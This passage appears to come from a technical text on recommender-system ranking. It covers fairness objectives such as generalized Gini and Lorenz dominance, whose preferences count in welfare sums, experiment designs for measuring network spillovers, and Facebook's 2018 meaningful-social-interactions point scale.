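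Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, argue for the generalized Gini function. It lets a designer put extra weight on, say, the worst-off tenth of users, which is easier to explain than an exponent. It is related to the ordinary Gini index, but minimizing that index on its own is risky because it gives a perfect score of 0 whether everyone has 1 or everyone has 5. This isn't a problem when the total is fixed, as is the number of views available across a set of feeds.

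The generalized Gini function is harder to maximize because its weights jump whenever two people swap ranks. Do and Usunier smooth out the jumps, then reduce the smoothing as the calculation goes on. On music, film and friend-matching tasks with up to 15,000 users and items, their method gave better trade-offs between user satisfaction and evenly spread exposure than the methods they compared it with.

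### Ranking with Lorenz curves

People who disagree about which function to use can still agree on rejecting some outcomes. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) identifies such outcomes using the generalized Lorenz curve, which shows the running total of people's welfare, counted from worst-off to best-off. In Setting 2, the running totals are 2, 11 and 27. One outcome Lorenz-dominates another if its curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere.

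A hypothetical Setting 5 gives Ann 20, Ben 5 and Cara 1. Its running totals are 1, 6 and 26, so Setting 2 dominates it, even though Ann would prefer Setting 5. All five functions rank Setting 2 higher. The curves for the original four settings cross one another, so Lorenz dominance doesn't rank them.

Do and colleagues apply the idea to users and the people who make the items, both at once. A user's welfare is the value of the items shown to them, with more weight on items near the top. A creator's welfare is exposure, added up over all users. A ranking is Lorenz-efficient if no other ranking improves the curve for one group without worsening it for the other. They find such rankings by maximizing

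(1 − λ) Σ ψ(user's welfare) + λ Σ ψ(creator's exposure)

where ψ is a concave function and λ sets the relative importance of creators. A parameter α, which can differ between the two groups, sets how concave ψ is. An α just below 1 is close to a plain sum, 0 gives logarithms, and a very negative value approaches a rule that helps the worst-off person first, then the next, and so on. Any maximum is Lorenz-efficient when α is below 1 for both groups and λ is strictly between 0 and 1.

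Creators influence the ranking here only because the objective is concave in their exposure. Adding a plain sum of their exposure would change nothing, because each view given to one creator is taken from another and the total stays the same.

One creator's exposure depends on everybody's feed, so the ranker can't simply solve each feed on its own. Do and colleagues use a procedure called the Frank–Wolfe algorithm:

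1. Start with each user's ordinary ranking and calculate everyone's welfare.
2. Work out how much a small gain to each user and each creator would add to the objective.
3. Score each item for each user as the user's weight times the item's value to them, plus the creator's weight, and sort.
4. Mix the new rankings with the old ones, giving the new ones a smaller share each time, and repeat from step 2.

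Each round needs only one sort per user. The score in step 3 is the weighted corrected score from earlier, with the creator's exposure as the only effect on others.

A popular alternative is to give each item exposure in proportion to its total value to users. Do and colleagues prove that this can both leave users worse off and make exposure less equal. In one family of constructed cases, users get five-sixths of the total welfare they could have had. When users are recommended to one another, as on a dating app, requiring equal welfare can reduce everyone's welfare to zero.

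In an experiment with the listening histories of about 1,900 Last.fm users and the 2,500 most popular items, the welfare method gave users more benefit than the three alternatives whenever the Gini index of exposure was 0.5 or lower. When inequality of exposure was measured by standard deviation instead, a method that directly penalizes the standard deviation did best.

A second experiment, on 13,000 Twitter users, recommended people who might follow each other. Moving α from 1 to −5 raised the combined welfare of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280. Total welfare fell from about 17,000 to 6,400, an overall loss of roughly 66 units for each unit the bottom tenth gained. Few people would knowingly accept that trade. Milder values of α gave less extreme results.

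Both experiments treated estimated preferences as people's true preferences, so they test the sorting method but give little evidence about whether anyone would be happier. The researchers acknowledge that clicks and likes are only proxies, and that the method relies on comparing welfare between people. The method also leaves out targets such as Ruth.

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Recommender Ecosystems*, list vendors, advertisers, regulators and rival platforms as affected parties alongside users and creators. They argue that designers should write down a social-welfare function covering everyone affected, so that they have to state which trade-offs they would make. In their example, sending one almost indifferent viewer to a less popular creator keeps that creator on the service but leaves the viewer and the more popular creator slightly worse off. Whether this is an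 improvement depends on the function. Some aims, such as avoiding a fragmented society, may not be reflected in any one person's welfare. The company can also include its own revenue, but then it is deciding how much its own interests count against everyone else's.

### Working out the weights from a company's choices

If a company won't say what its welfare weights are, outsiders might try to infer them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method for public programmes that rank people for help. If household i comes before household j, then, allowing for errors, the policy is consistent with

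μᵢ × (benefit to i) > μⱼ × (benefit to j)

A full ranking gives many of these inequalities. The method uses a randomized trial to estimate how much each household would benefit, then finds the weights that make the observed ranking most likely.

The same ranking can fit opposite values, depending on how much each group benefits. A programme that puts poor households first may give them more weight, but it may also weight everyone equally if the poor benefit more, or give the poor less weight if they benefit much more. Björkegren and colleagues found that PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, was more likely to include indigenous households. Yet these households benefited so much that the ranking was consistent with a weight 11.7% lower than for other households. The implied weight also fell by 0.14% for each 1% of extra income and rose by 5.7% for each extra person in the household.

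A company's launch decisions could be used in the same way. If it keeps the change in which Ann gained 0.10 and Ben lost 0.04, Ben's weight is at most 2.5 times Ann's. If it also rejects a change in which Ann would gain 0.06 and Ben would lose 0.03, his weight is at least twice hers, so the company seems to favour Ben.

But these weights apply to likes. If a like from Ben reflects four times as much enjoyment as one from Ann, his weight per unit of enjoyment is only 0.5 to 0.625 times hers, and the company favours Ann. The company's launch decisions reveal only the weight per unit of welfare multiplied by the welfare behind each like. Without a common unit of welfare, no number of launch decisions can separate the two.

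The method also assumes that the decision-maker places no value on any outcome missing from the model. If the company kept the first change because Ann sees more adverts, the analyst would wrongly attribute the decision to concern for Ann. Björkegren and colleagues note that their estimates are values consistent with a policy, which may differ from what the policymakers had in mind.

### Envy, malice and other people's reading

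So far we have counted every gain and loss and questioned only how much weight each should get, but some people doubt that all of them should count. Suppose 300 people each get 0.5 units of pleasure from Tom's post, entirely from seeing Ruth humiliated, and Ruth loses 100. The total is +50, so a utilitarian ranker would show the post, but pleasure in her humiliation seems a poor reason to show it.

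John Harsanyi, an economist who defended adding up everyone's utility, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require us to help them hurt another. On this view, the 150 units of malicious pleasure don't count, so the post's total is −100.

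One objection to the exclusion is that it needs a prior judgement about which preferences are bad, so the total no longer rests on people's preferences alone. The boundary is also hard to draw. When Joe minds that Tom's like count is higher than his, he may be envious, or he may have a fair complaint about how the ranker treats bakers. Even if he is envious, he still feels hurt, and someone who thinks that welfare consists of how people feel has no obvious reason to ignore that hurt, though they might ignore his wish to see Tom fail.

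A ranker would have trouble applying the exclusion anyway, since a like for the wit of Tom's post looks the same as a like for its cruelty. The total is 60 − 100 = −40 if wit accounts for 40% of the pleasure, but 120 − 100 = +20 if it accounts for 80%.

Dislike of what other people read raises a related problem. If a million people each lose 0.001 units from knowing that strangers read gossip, their combined loss is 1,000. Counting that loss would let them remove gossip from Nina's feed even if they never see any themselves. Ruth also objects to what other people read, but the post affects her life through lost respect and unpleasant messages, and some of that would happen even if she never found out about the post. The million people lose nothing unless they know, or imagine, what Nina is reading. This distinction helps, but it would also leave out the part of Ruth's distress that depends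 on her knowing about the post.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that respecting everybody's preferences can conflict with letting people choose for themselves. His example involves one copy of a racy novel and two men, a prude and one who enjoys shocking prudes. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

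If each man decides about his own reading, the prude doesn't read the book and the other man does. But both would prefer that the prude read it instead of the other man. So the principle that people should control their own reading conflicts with the Pareto principle, which says to make any change that everyone prefers. Boutilier and colleagues cite Sen's work as a reason to question even the Pareto principle.

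Some invented numbers show what this could do to a feed.

| Who reads it | Prude's welfare | Other man's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The prude | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The other man | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A ranker that maximizes the total would show the book to the prude, who doesn't want to read it. If the ranker counted only how each man feels about reading the book himself, the prude would lose 1 by reading it and the other man would gain 2, so the other man would get it. That seems better, and it is a reason to exclude meddlesome preferences when counting effects on others, while still counting harms such as harassment.

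### Muting one person for the benefit of five

Leaving out preferences about other people doesn't always protect the person who loses. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, model a platform that chooses whose posts each user sees. Each user then takes an action, such as deciding how much to take part in a political campaign. Her welfare is

−(1 − α) × (distance from her ideal action)² − α × (average squared distance from other people's actions)

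so α now measures how much she wants to match others. Her ideal depends on her own type, high or low, and on the general mood, which the model takes to be the sum of everyone's posts. Posts tend to reflect their authors' types, so reading one tells her something about the mood and about how its author is likely to act.

Total action in this model depends only on how many people read each post, so a platform that cares only about that total has no reason to care who the readers are. Users do, because who reads a post affects their welfare. In an example with two users of each type, giving a low-type user's post one more reader raised total welfare by 0.40 or 0.18 if the reader was a high type (depending on which one) and lowered it by 0.54 if the reader was the other low type.

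Another example has five high types and one low type. Hiding the low type's posts from everyone raises expected total welfare from −7.1805 to −7.0450. Each high type gains 0.1700, while the low type, who was already the worst off, loses 0.7147.

The five high types gain because muting the low type moves their actions closer to their ideals. Users expect an even mix of types, so the five think the others are lower than they really are, and they lower their own actions to fit in. Muting the low type makes them overestimate the mood, so they raise their actions again. This improves average accuracy by 0.97, while extra noise and extra disagreement reduce the gain by 0.29 and 0.54.

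The company might decide not to count users' wish to match other people, on the grounds that it is a preference about other people's behaviour. If users still act on that wish, excluding it raises the gain from muting from 0.14 to 0.68, because the total no longer includes the loss from disagreement.

A modestly higher welfare weight protects the muted user, since muting her lowers the weighted total once her weight is more than 1.19 times everyone else's. Muting also scores worse than not muting under maximin and under the generalized Gini function with weights falling evenly from 1 to 1/6. The Nash product can't be used to compare the two because every welfare level in the example is negative.

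This result is purely theoretical, and it depends on users not realizing that the platform selects posts by their authors' types. The gain also disappears if the platform must choose a rule before it knows how many users of each type there are. At the same settings, muting raises the total only when the minority has four members or fewer and the majority is large enough. With a minority of five or six, showing everything to everyone was better at every majority size Chitiva and Hernández tried.

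Another example, with different settings, has three users of each type and shows each user only posts from the other type. Each of the six users gains 0.0063 compared with showing everything to everyone, so the change raises total welfare under any positive welfare weights. The gain comes entirely from users acting more alike, while their actions move further from their ideals. If the company doesn't count users' wish to match others, the total gain of 0.038 becomes a loss of 0.072.

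## Measuring spillovers when users affect one another

So far we have assumed that someone can supply e, the effect of a showing on other people. The obvious way to estimate it is with an A/B test, which companies already run on most changes to their rankers. But an A/B test works only if treating one group of users doesn't affect the other.

Suppose a company builds a ranker that prompts more kind comments and gives it to a random half of its users. Nina gets it and Omar doesn't. Nina leaves more comments on Joe's posts about bread, so Joe posts more, and Omar sees the extra posts too. When the company compares the two groups, it subtracts Omar's gain from Nina's.

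The problem is worse for creators. Whichever group Joe is in, about half his readers have the new ranker, and the same is true for every other creator. If a full launch would make creators post 4% more, both groups will post about 2% more during the test, and the company will see no difference between them. Su and Yan (2026) point out in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* that a bigger sample can't fix this, because there is no difference to detect.

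Statisticians call this interference: one participant's outcome depends on how the experiment treats others.

### What a launch does and what a test reports

The company wants to know the global treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everybody has the new ranker minus the average outcome if nobody does. A user-randomized test instead reports the difference between people who have it and people who don't, while both live in a half-changed network. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, use a simple model to compare the two:

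Yᵢ = α + β Zᵢ + γ ρᵢ + noise

In the linear model Yᵢ = α + βZᵢ + γρᵢ + εᵢ, Yᵢ is person i's outcome, Zᵢ is 1 if they have the new ranker and 0 if not, and ρᵢ is the share of their contacts who have it. A full launch raises both Zᵢ and ρᵢ from 0 to 1, so the global effect is β + γ. In a user-randomized test, the two groups have about the same share of treated contacts, so the γ term cancels out when we compare them and the test estimates only β. If β is 2 and γ is 3, the test estimates an effect of 2 when the effect of a full launch is 5.

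The test can even get the sign wrong. With β = −1 and γ = 3, it shows a loss although a launch would bring a gain of 2. Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) describe how this could happen in *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*. Putting more complex posts in people's feeds may lower their immediate engagement but lead them to share more, which raises engagement among those who receive what they share.

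Trencséni (2023), in *Monte Carlo Experiments of Network Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials*, simulated the problem. In his model, each person makes 1 post per period, plus 0.01 for every post their contacts made in the previous period. With 50 contacts each, average output settles at 2. He then raised the base rate by 0.05 for a random 2% of people. They posted about 2.5% more than the control group, but a full launch would have raised posting by 5%. Nearly all of the treated people's contacts were untreated, so the treated people got little extra encouragement in return. With 10 contacts each, the test measured a 4.5% increase, much closer to the effect of a full launch.

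Competition causes the opposite error. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi et al., 2020) gives the example of a food delivery app that gets treated users to order faster. These users take the available drivers, so the control group does worse and the test overstates the benefit. Creators who compete for places in a feed could produce the same kind of error.

### Randomizing whole clusters

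A cluster-randomized experiment tries to put people and their contacts in the same group. It has four steps:

1. Draw a graph of who interacts with whom, with stronger links for people who interact more.
2. Divide the graph into clusters that have many links inside them and few between them.
3. Toss a coin for each cluster and give everyone in it the same version.
4. Compare people in treated clusters with people in control clusters.

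In the linear model, the estimate from this test is roughly β + γ × (share of a person's contacts inside their own cluster). With β = 2, γ = 3 and 40% of contacts inside, the estimate is 3.2, which is closer to the full effect of β + γ = 5 than β alone is, but still well short of it.

Bigger clusters contain more of the links between users, so they reduce the bias from spillovers. But they also leave fewer units to randomize, and users in the same cluster tend to behave alike, so a million users in a thousand clusters provide much less information than a million users randomized individually. A single cluster containing everybody would eliminate spillovers between groups only by leaving no comparison group.

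Randomizing by cluster reduces bias but increases the standard error, so it is better only when the spillover is large enough. Suppose the standard error is 0.1 with user randomization and 0.5 with clusters. With γ = 3, the typical total error (the square root of bias squared plus standard error squared) is 3.0 for the user-randomized test and 1.9 for the clustered one. With γ = 0.3, the errors are 0.32 and 0.53, so the user-randomized test is better despite its bias. Karrer and colleagues expect this to be true of many product changes at Facebook.

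Real networks are hard to divide into clusters with few links between them. When LinkedIn divided its network into 10,000 equal clusters, the average member had only about 20% of their connections inside their own cluster, according to Saint-Jacques and colleagues. Facebook's researchers, working with a graph of about 2 billion nodes and 90 billion links, found that clusters of varying size kept far more links inside them than equal-sized clusters did, with about the same statistical power. They also regained some precision by adjusting for how each cluster behaved before the experiment.

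### Running both kinds of test at once

A company can use a mixed design to check whether it needed clusters. It randomly splits the clusters into two sets, then assigns the new version person by person in one set and cluster by cluster in the other. The two estimates should differ only by chance if there is no interference. Under the linear model, interference adds a gap of about γ times the share of contacts inside clusters.

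Pouget-Abadie and colleagues ran such a test on a new LinkedIn feed ranker in August 2016, with several million people in each set. Their 3,000 equal clusters contained 28% of the network's links. Two months after launch, the gap between the two estimates had a p-value of 0.048, compared with 0.68 before launch. This is modest evidence of interference, since the later p-value is barely under the usual threshold. The researchers disguised the units, so outsiders can't tell how big the spillover was. In the linear model, the full spillover would be about 3.5 times the gap.

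Facebook made mixed experiments the default in its system for network tests, and Karrer and colleagues reported two of them. One lasted two weeks and tested a new layout for replying to stories, which are short posts that viewers can answer privately. The new layout replaced a scrolling row of emojis with a single thumb or heart that people had to tap to see the rest. The table gives the estimated effects with 95% confidence intervals.

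| Outcome | Randomized by cluster | Randomized by user |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji replies given | −23.84% ± 0.69 | −23.62% ± 0.16 |
| Text replies given | +11.06% ± 0.56 | +11.76% ± 0.17 |
| Emoji replies received | −6.37% ± 0.87 | +0.73% ± 2.44 |
| Text replies received | +2.01% ± 0.56 | −0.13% ± 0.26 |
| Creators who got any feedback | −1.16% ± 0.21 | −0.21% ± 0.08 |
| Daily active creators | −0.25% ± 0.18 | −0.17% ± 0.07 |

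The two designs gave similar results for what viewers did, but only the clustered one detected the fall in emoji replies that creators received. Even that estimate must be too small, because every emoji reply given is also one received, so after a full launch both totals should fall by something like 24%. The clusters contained only about 40% of interactions, so creators in treated clusters still heard from many viewers with the old layout. The effect of a full launch on the number of active creators may also have been larger than 0.25%.

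Karrer and colleagues describe the user-randomized effects on creators as not significant, but the intervals in their table exclude zero for daily active creators, the number of creators with feedback and the percentage with feedback. Creators also watch stories, so the new layout may have affected them directly. The two designs produced similar estimates for daily active creators. The better evidence of a spillover comes from comparing the two treated groups directly, which shows 0.18% fewer active creators in the clustered group than in the user-randomized group, give or take 0.14.

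The other experiment tested a change to Facebook's job listings that moved jobs with few applications up the page. The team first randomized by user and found that applications to jobs that had none so far rose by 71.8%. But once a treated user applied to such a job, the job no longer counted as having none, so a control user who would have applied to it anyway no longer added to the control total.

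The team then randomized by commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, since most people look for jobs near home. The estimate fell to 49.7%. The geographic test also let the team measure effects on employers for the first time. Employers were an estimated 17.0% more likely to post another job, with an interval from about 1% to 33%. This seems to be a real benefit to people other than the viewer, but its size is very uncertain. There are fewer than 20,000 commuting zones in the world, which limits the precision of any such test. The researchers chose these two experiments as illustrations, so the results don't show how common large spillovers are.

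*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The researchers tested one set of changes meant to increase sharing in a user-randomized test and a clustered test at the same time. For the clustered test, they divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters, with a cap on cluster size. The number of shares rose by 7.8% in the user-randomized test and 26.6% in the clustered one. Seven-day retention rose by 0.05% and 0.13%, respectively. The paper's text calls the smaller retention effect insignificant, but its results table marks it as significant at the 5% level.

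The clusters contained spillovers well by the researchers' measure. Among shares that treated users sent to someone in either the treated or the control group, 90% stayed in the treated group, compared with 50% under user randomization. But this measure leaves out shares to the great majority of users, who were in neither group. Only 44.7% of all shares on the app stayed within a cluster. Much of what treated users shared therefore probably went to people without the changes, and even 26.6% may understate the effect of a full launch.

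Min and colleagues also made their estimates more precise. They trained a model on behaviour from before the experiment, used it to predict each group's results, and removed the predictable part of the variation. On day 28 of a retention test, the unadjusted estimate was 0.169% (interval −0.317% to 0.655%) and the adjusted estimate was 0.122% (interval 0.001% to 0.244%). The adjustment cut the variance by 94%, but it does not reduce leakage.

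Treated contacts are especially scarce early on, when companies often give a change to fewer than 10% of users. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster*, a 2026 paper, proposes relying on people whose contacts all belong to their own cluster, since they experience something close to a full launch. These people may be unusual, for instance because they have few contacts, so the analyst still has to extrapolate to everyone else.

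### Treating someone's contacts

If the company mainly wants to know what reaches Joe from his readers, it can build the experiment around him. In an ego-cluster experiment, Joe is the ego, the person whose behaviour the company measures, and his contacts are the alters. LinkedIn's original version worked like this:

1. Choose around 200,000 egos and assign each of them as many of their contacts as possible.
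2. Toss a coin for each ego. Heads gives the new ranker to all of that ego's assigned contacts, and tails gives them the old one.
3. Keep the egos themselves on the same version.
4. Compare the egos whose contacts got the new ranker with those whose contacts got the old one.

Since all the egos have the same version, the comparison isolates the spillover, which is γ in the linear model. If each ego had the same version as their contacts, the comparison would measure β + γ instead.

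The design needs a lot of people. LinkedIn had to assign versions to 10 million members to get those 200,000 egos. *Ego Group Partition*, a 2024 paper on improving the method, identifies the resulting low statistical power as a weakness. The design also assumes that only a person's immediate contacts matter. If the new ranker affects Joe because his readers' friends start talking about bread, the experiment will miss some of that effect.

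Another difficulty is that clusters overlap. Nina can have only one version of the ranker, but she reads both Joe and Tom, who may be assigned to different sides of the test. Suppose a quarter of each ego's contacts belong to other clusters, and half of those have the new ranker. Then 87.5% of contacts have the new ranker for an ego on the treated side, compared with 12.5% for an ego on the control side. The test therefore captures only 75% of the intended difference. LinkedIn calls the missing quarter the loss rate.

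Su and Yan found that removing every creator with a loss rate above 20% lowered the overall loss rate only from 30.0% to 28.7%, and left just 15% of creators. Their improved method removes the worst creators a few at a time and reassigns their viewers to the remaining ones after each round. After five rounds, the loss rate was 17.5% and 83% of creators remained. Su and Yan claim a threefold reduction in their abstract, but a drop from 30.0% to 17.5% is a 42% reduction.

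For job adverts, Su and Yan group employers who attract the same applicants and randomly assign each group as a whole. This cut the loss rate from 15.3% to 6.7% in an offline comparison, but the rate was about 16% in a live experiment. LinkedIn has used the newer methods to detect effects on creators and employers that it says it would otherwise have missed.

They also correct for the remaining leakage. If 80% of a treated creator's viewers are treated, compared with 20% of a control creator's, exposure differs by 60 percentage points, so they divide the measured effect by 0.6. The method tends to discard creators with large audiences, so they then reweight the results to match the full population of creators. The reweighting works only if the remaining creators respond like similar creators who were discarded.

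*Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (Cai, Zhang and Airoldi, 2023) measures a set of people who have no links to one another but may share contacts. By its formulas, a network of a million people with 50 contacts each would provide roughly 78,000 people to measure, compared with about 20,000 in an ego-cluster design, but the experimenter has less exact control over how many of each person's contacts get the treatment. *Optimal Experimental Design for Network Experiments under Interference* (August 2026) uses the network's structure to choose who gets the treatment, and estimates the direct, spillover and total effects separately. It relies on a linear model but allows people to respond to different degrees.

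Switching the whole service between the old and new rankers on alternate days would remove the need for clusters. Su and Yan reject this method for measuring effects on creators, because a comment on Monday may still affect what a creator posts on Thursday, when the other ranker is running.

### Encouraging people instead

A company can decide which ranker Nina gets, but it can only encourage her to comment on Joe's bread post, perhaps with a notification. In a peer encouragement experiment, the company randomly encourages some users' contacts, like Nina, and then measures the behavior of the users themselves, like Joe.

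Suppose that creators whose contacts got the notification receive 0.5 more comments each than other creators, and then write 0.02 more posts. Dividing 0.02 by 0.5 gives 0.04 extra posts per comment. The calculation compares all the creators in the two groups, whether or not anyone acted on the notification, so it isn't distorted by differences between people who comment and people who don't.

For the division to be valid, the notification must affect Joe only through the comments. If it also gets his readers to like his posts, the figure of 0.04 mixes the two effects. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) adds that the encouragement should be private, so that Nina's notification doesn't change whether Omar comments. The paper's design uses two intensities of encouragement across separate blocks of a network. *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally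 Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals* (2019) points out that notifications suit this kind of experiment because only the recipient sees them.

The estimate applies to comments that people left only because of the notification. These may be more perfunctory than ordinary comments, and so do less for Joe. They may also differ from the comments that a change in the ranker would bring. As with Diamond's congestion charge, the weight should be based on the effect of the extra comments it produces.

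### From a whole policy to one more showing

None of these experiments gives the ranker e for a single showing, because they measure the combined effect of a change to millions of showings. They also measure behaviour that the company records, whereas e is an effect on welfare.

Randomizing single showings is impractical because each one has too small an effect on the post's creator. Suppose that one more showing leads the creator to write 0.0001 more posts the following week, and that weekly output has a standard deviation of 3. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs 16 × variance / effect² participants, or about 14 billion creators. If the company instead changes the number of showings by 1,000 per treated creator and the effects add up, the total effect is 0.1 posts and 14,400 creators per group are enough.

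The natural approach is to measure the effect of a large change and divide by the size of that change. Su and Yan's correction measures the size in viewers. If treated creators write 0.06 more posts than control creators, have 300 viewers each, and differ in exposure by 60 percentage points, the effect is 0.06 / (300 × 0.6), or about 0.0003 posts per treated viewer. If each treated viewer saw two extra posts by the creator, that is about 0.00017 per showing.

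The division assumes that every viewer adds the same amount for Joe, from the first to the 300th. When people's choices reinforce one another, the average can have the wrong sign for a single change. In the earlier gardening example, moving both Nina and Omar raises total welfare by 2 per showing, but moving only one of them lowers it. An experiment that moved both would correctly show that the full change is worth making, but a ranker that credited each showing with 2 would count the first one as a gain when it lowers welfare on its own.

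An average over all posts also treats cruel posts the same as benign ones. Experiments that promote different kinds of post can help separate their effects. Suppose one change adds 10 comments on family posts and 5 on political posts, and lowers other people's welfare by 10 units. A second change adds 2 family comments and 8 political ones, and lowers others' welfare by 44 units. Together, these results imply that each family comment raises others' welfare by 2 units and each political comment lowers it by 6, provided that a comment of each kind has the same effect in both experiments and nothing else changed. Separating the effects of many kinds of post takes many experiments, each with its own error.

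For sharing, a company can follow the chain from one viewer to the next. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects*, estimate the effect of a full launch from an ordinary user-randomized test and records of who shared what with whom. Let D be the number of views that people find for themselves and S the number that come from sharing. In the simplest version, each view leads to r more views on average, so

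S = r (D + S), which gives S = rD / (1 − r)

With r = 0.10, a thousand views that people find for themselves lead to 111 more. If a new feature raises r to 0.12, the same thousand views lead to 136 more, an increase of 23%. Counting only the first round of sharing would give an increase of 20%. In principle, a ranker could estimate a separate r for each post and credit a view with the r / (1 − r) views expected to follow.

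The method requires records that link each shared view to one sender. It also requires r to be below 1, since otherwise the chain would never die out. The model treats the views people find for themselves as fixed, so if Omar watches a shared video instead of one he would have found on his own, the method still counts it as a gain. Cheng and colleagues can substitute viewing time or another measure for views, but someone still has to specify whether an extra minute is good for Omar.

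Training a model on past records to predict what follows each showing is the only approach that readily gives a different number for every viewer and post. Its estimates can be biased because friends resemble each other and react to the same events. If Nina comments more and Joe posts more in the week of the village fair, the model may count his extra posts as an effect of her comments. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) compared estimates of this kind with experimental ones and found that their accuracy varied substantially with the method of adjustment.

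| Approach | What it estimates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Divide an experiment's effect by the number of extra showings | One average for all posts | Effects add up, and the change worked only through those showings |
| Compare experiments that promote different kinds of post | An average for each kind | Each kind has the same effect in every experiment |
| Encourage contacts to act | The effect of one extra comment | The encouragement is private and works only through comments |
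| Follow chains of shares | Further views per view | Records identify the sender, and shared views don't replace others |
| Predict from past records | A number for each viewer and post | No unrecorded cause affects both the showing and what follows |

Combining prediction with experiments is probably the most promising approach. A company could add up a model's predictions for all the showings that a new ranker changes, then run an ego-cluster test of that ranker. If the model predicts 50,000 extra posts from creators and the test measures 20,000, the company could multiply every prediction by 0.4. That would correct the average, but it wouldn't show whether the model had confused Tom's posts with Joe's. Testing different kinds of post separately would help detect such errors.

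Inferring welfare from behaviour requires a further judgement. Creators who get more comments may post more because they enjoy it or because they feel they have to keep up. Experiments can measure survey answers instead, but far fewer people answer a survey than use the app, and the designs above already need millions of users to detect small effects.

Effects on targets, the people posts are about, are even harder to measure because the graphs in these experiments record only who reads or messages whom. A company could treat Ruth as the ego and the people likely to read about her as the alters, then ask her how her week went. But it would first have to work out that Tom's post is about her, and it could find her only if she had an account. The results would still omit her son, who has no account.

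## Ranking by the conversation a post provokes

In 2018 Facebook redesigned its main feed to favor posts that start conversations. Part of a post's new score depended on how many comments and shares Facebook expected from other people after the viewer shared it. The ranker therefore counted some effects that Nina's own predicted actions leave out. Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

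### What Facebook said it wanted

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends, such as a request for travel tips, and rank those higher. Facebook already considered how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post, and would add this prediction to those signals. Posts from friends and family would get priority over posts from publishers and businesses, which would lose reach because space in the feed is limited. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

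Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that research had found passive viewing, especially of video, to be worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Facebook's second motive was to reverse a decline in engagement. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal investigation based on the leaked documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. Original posts by ordinary people had been falling for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible but call for different tests of success, because the company can measure a recovery in engagement by counting comments but has to ask people whether they are better off.

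### The points

Facebook's new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave each kind of interaction a number of points. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same leak, traces the original scale to an internal note of 21 December 2017, which set the points for the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz give the same points except for event RSVPs.

| Period | Interaction | Points | Source |
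|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2018 | Like | 1 | Hagey and Horwitz; Metz |
| First half of 2018 | Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 | Hagey and Horwitz; Metz |
| First half of 2018 | RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 | 15 in Metz, 30 in Hagey and Horwitz |
| First half of 2018 | "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | Hagey and Horwitz; Metz |
| First half of 2018 | Any interaction between members of the same group | × 0.5 | Metz |
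| First half of 2018 | Any interaction between strangers | × 0.3 | Metz |
| Before the change planned for October 2020 | "Angry" reaction | 1.5 | Metz |
| From about 1 October 2020, as planned | "Angry" reaction | 0 | Metz |

An interaction counted as "significant", whether or not it was kind, if it contained at least about five different words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video.

Facebook used the points to measure whether the new feed was working. It then organized the feed to produce as many points as it could, so treating them as ranking weights is a fair approximation.

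Facebook had a little over a month to choose the point values. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also analysed experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The points for a comment therefore partly reflected its spillover on the creator who received it.

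But Joe might also post again to answer an insult, so writing more posts doesn't necessarily mean he is better off. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, told Metz that the work looked quite limited because the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of their posts or of the comments on them.

The survey also found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The scale doesn't obviously reflect this. A significant comment earned thirty times as many points as a like, while an interaction with a stranger lost only 70% of its points. If interactions between friends counted in full, a significant comment from a stranger earned 9 points and a friend's like earned 1.

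### Two predictions about the same post

When the ranker scores Tom's post for Nina, it can predict the chance that she will comment, which belongs in the ordinary sum of her predicted actions. It can also predict downstream interactions, meaning how much other people will comment, react and share as a result of what she does.

Facebook's second prediction was called "downstream MSI". Hagey and Horwitz describe it as raising a post's place in someone's feed if people further down the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. The press accounts don't include the formula, but a term of this kind has the form

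D(i,k) = Σₐ pₐ(i,k) × nₐ(i,k)

where pₐ(i,k) is the chance that viewer i takes action a, such as commenting or resharing, and nₐ(i,k) is the number of points expected from other people's later interactions if she does.

Suppose Nina has a 4% chance of liking Tom's post, a 6% chance of writing a significant comment and a 2% chance of resharing it without adding anything. On the 2018 scale, her own actions are worth 0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 30 + 0.02 × 5, or 1.94 points.

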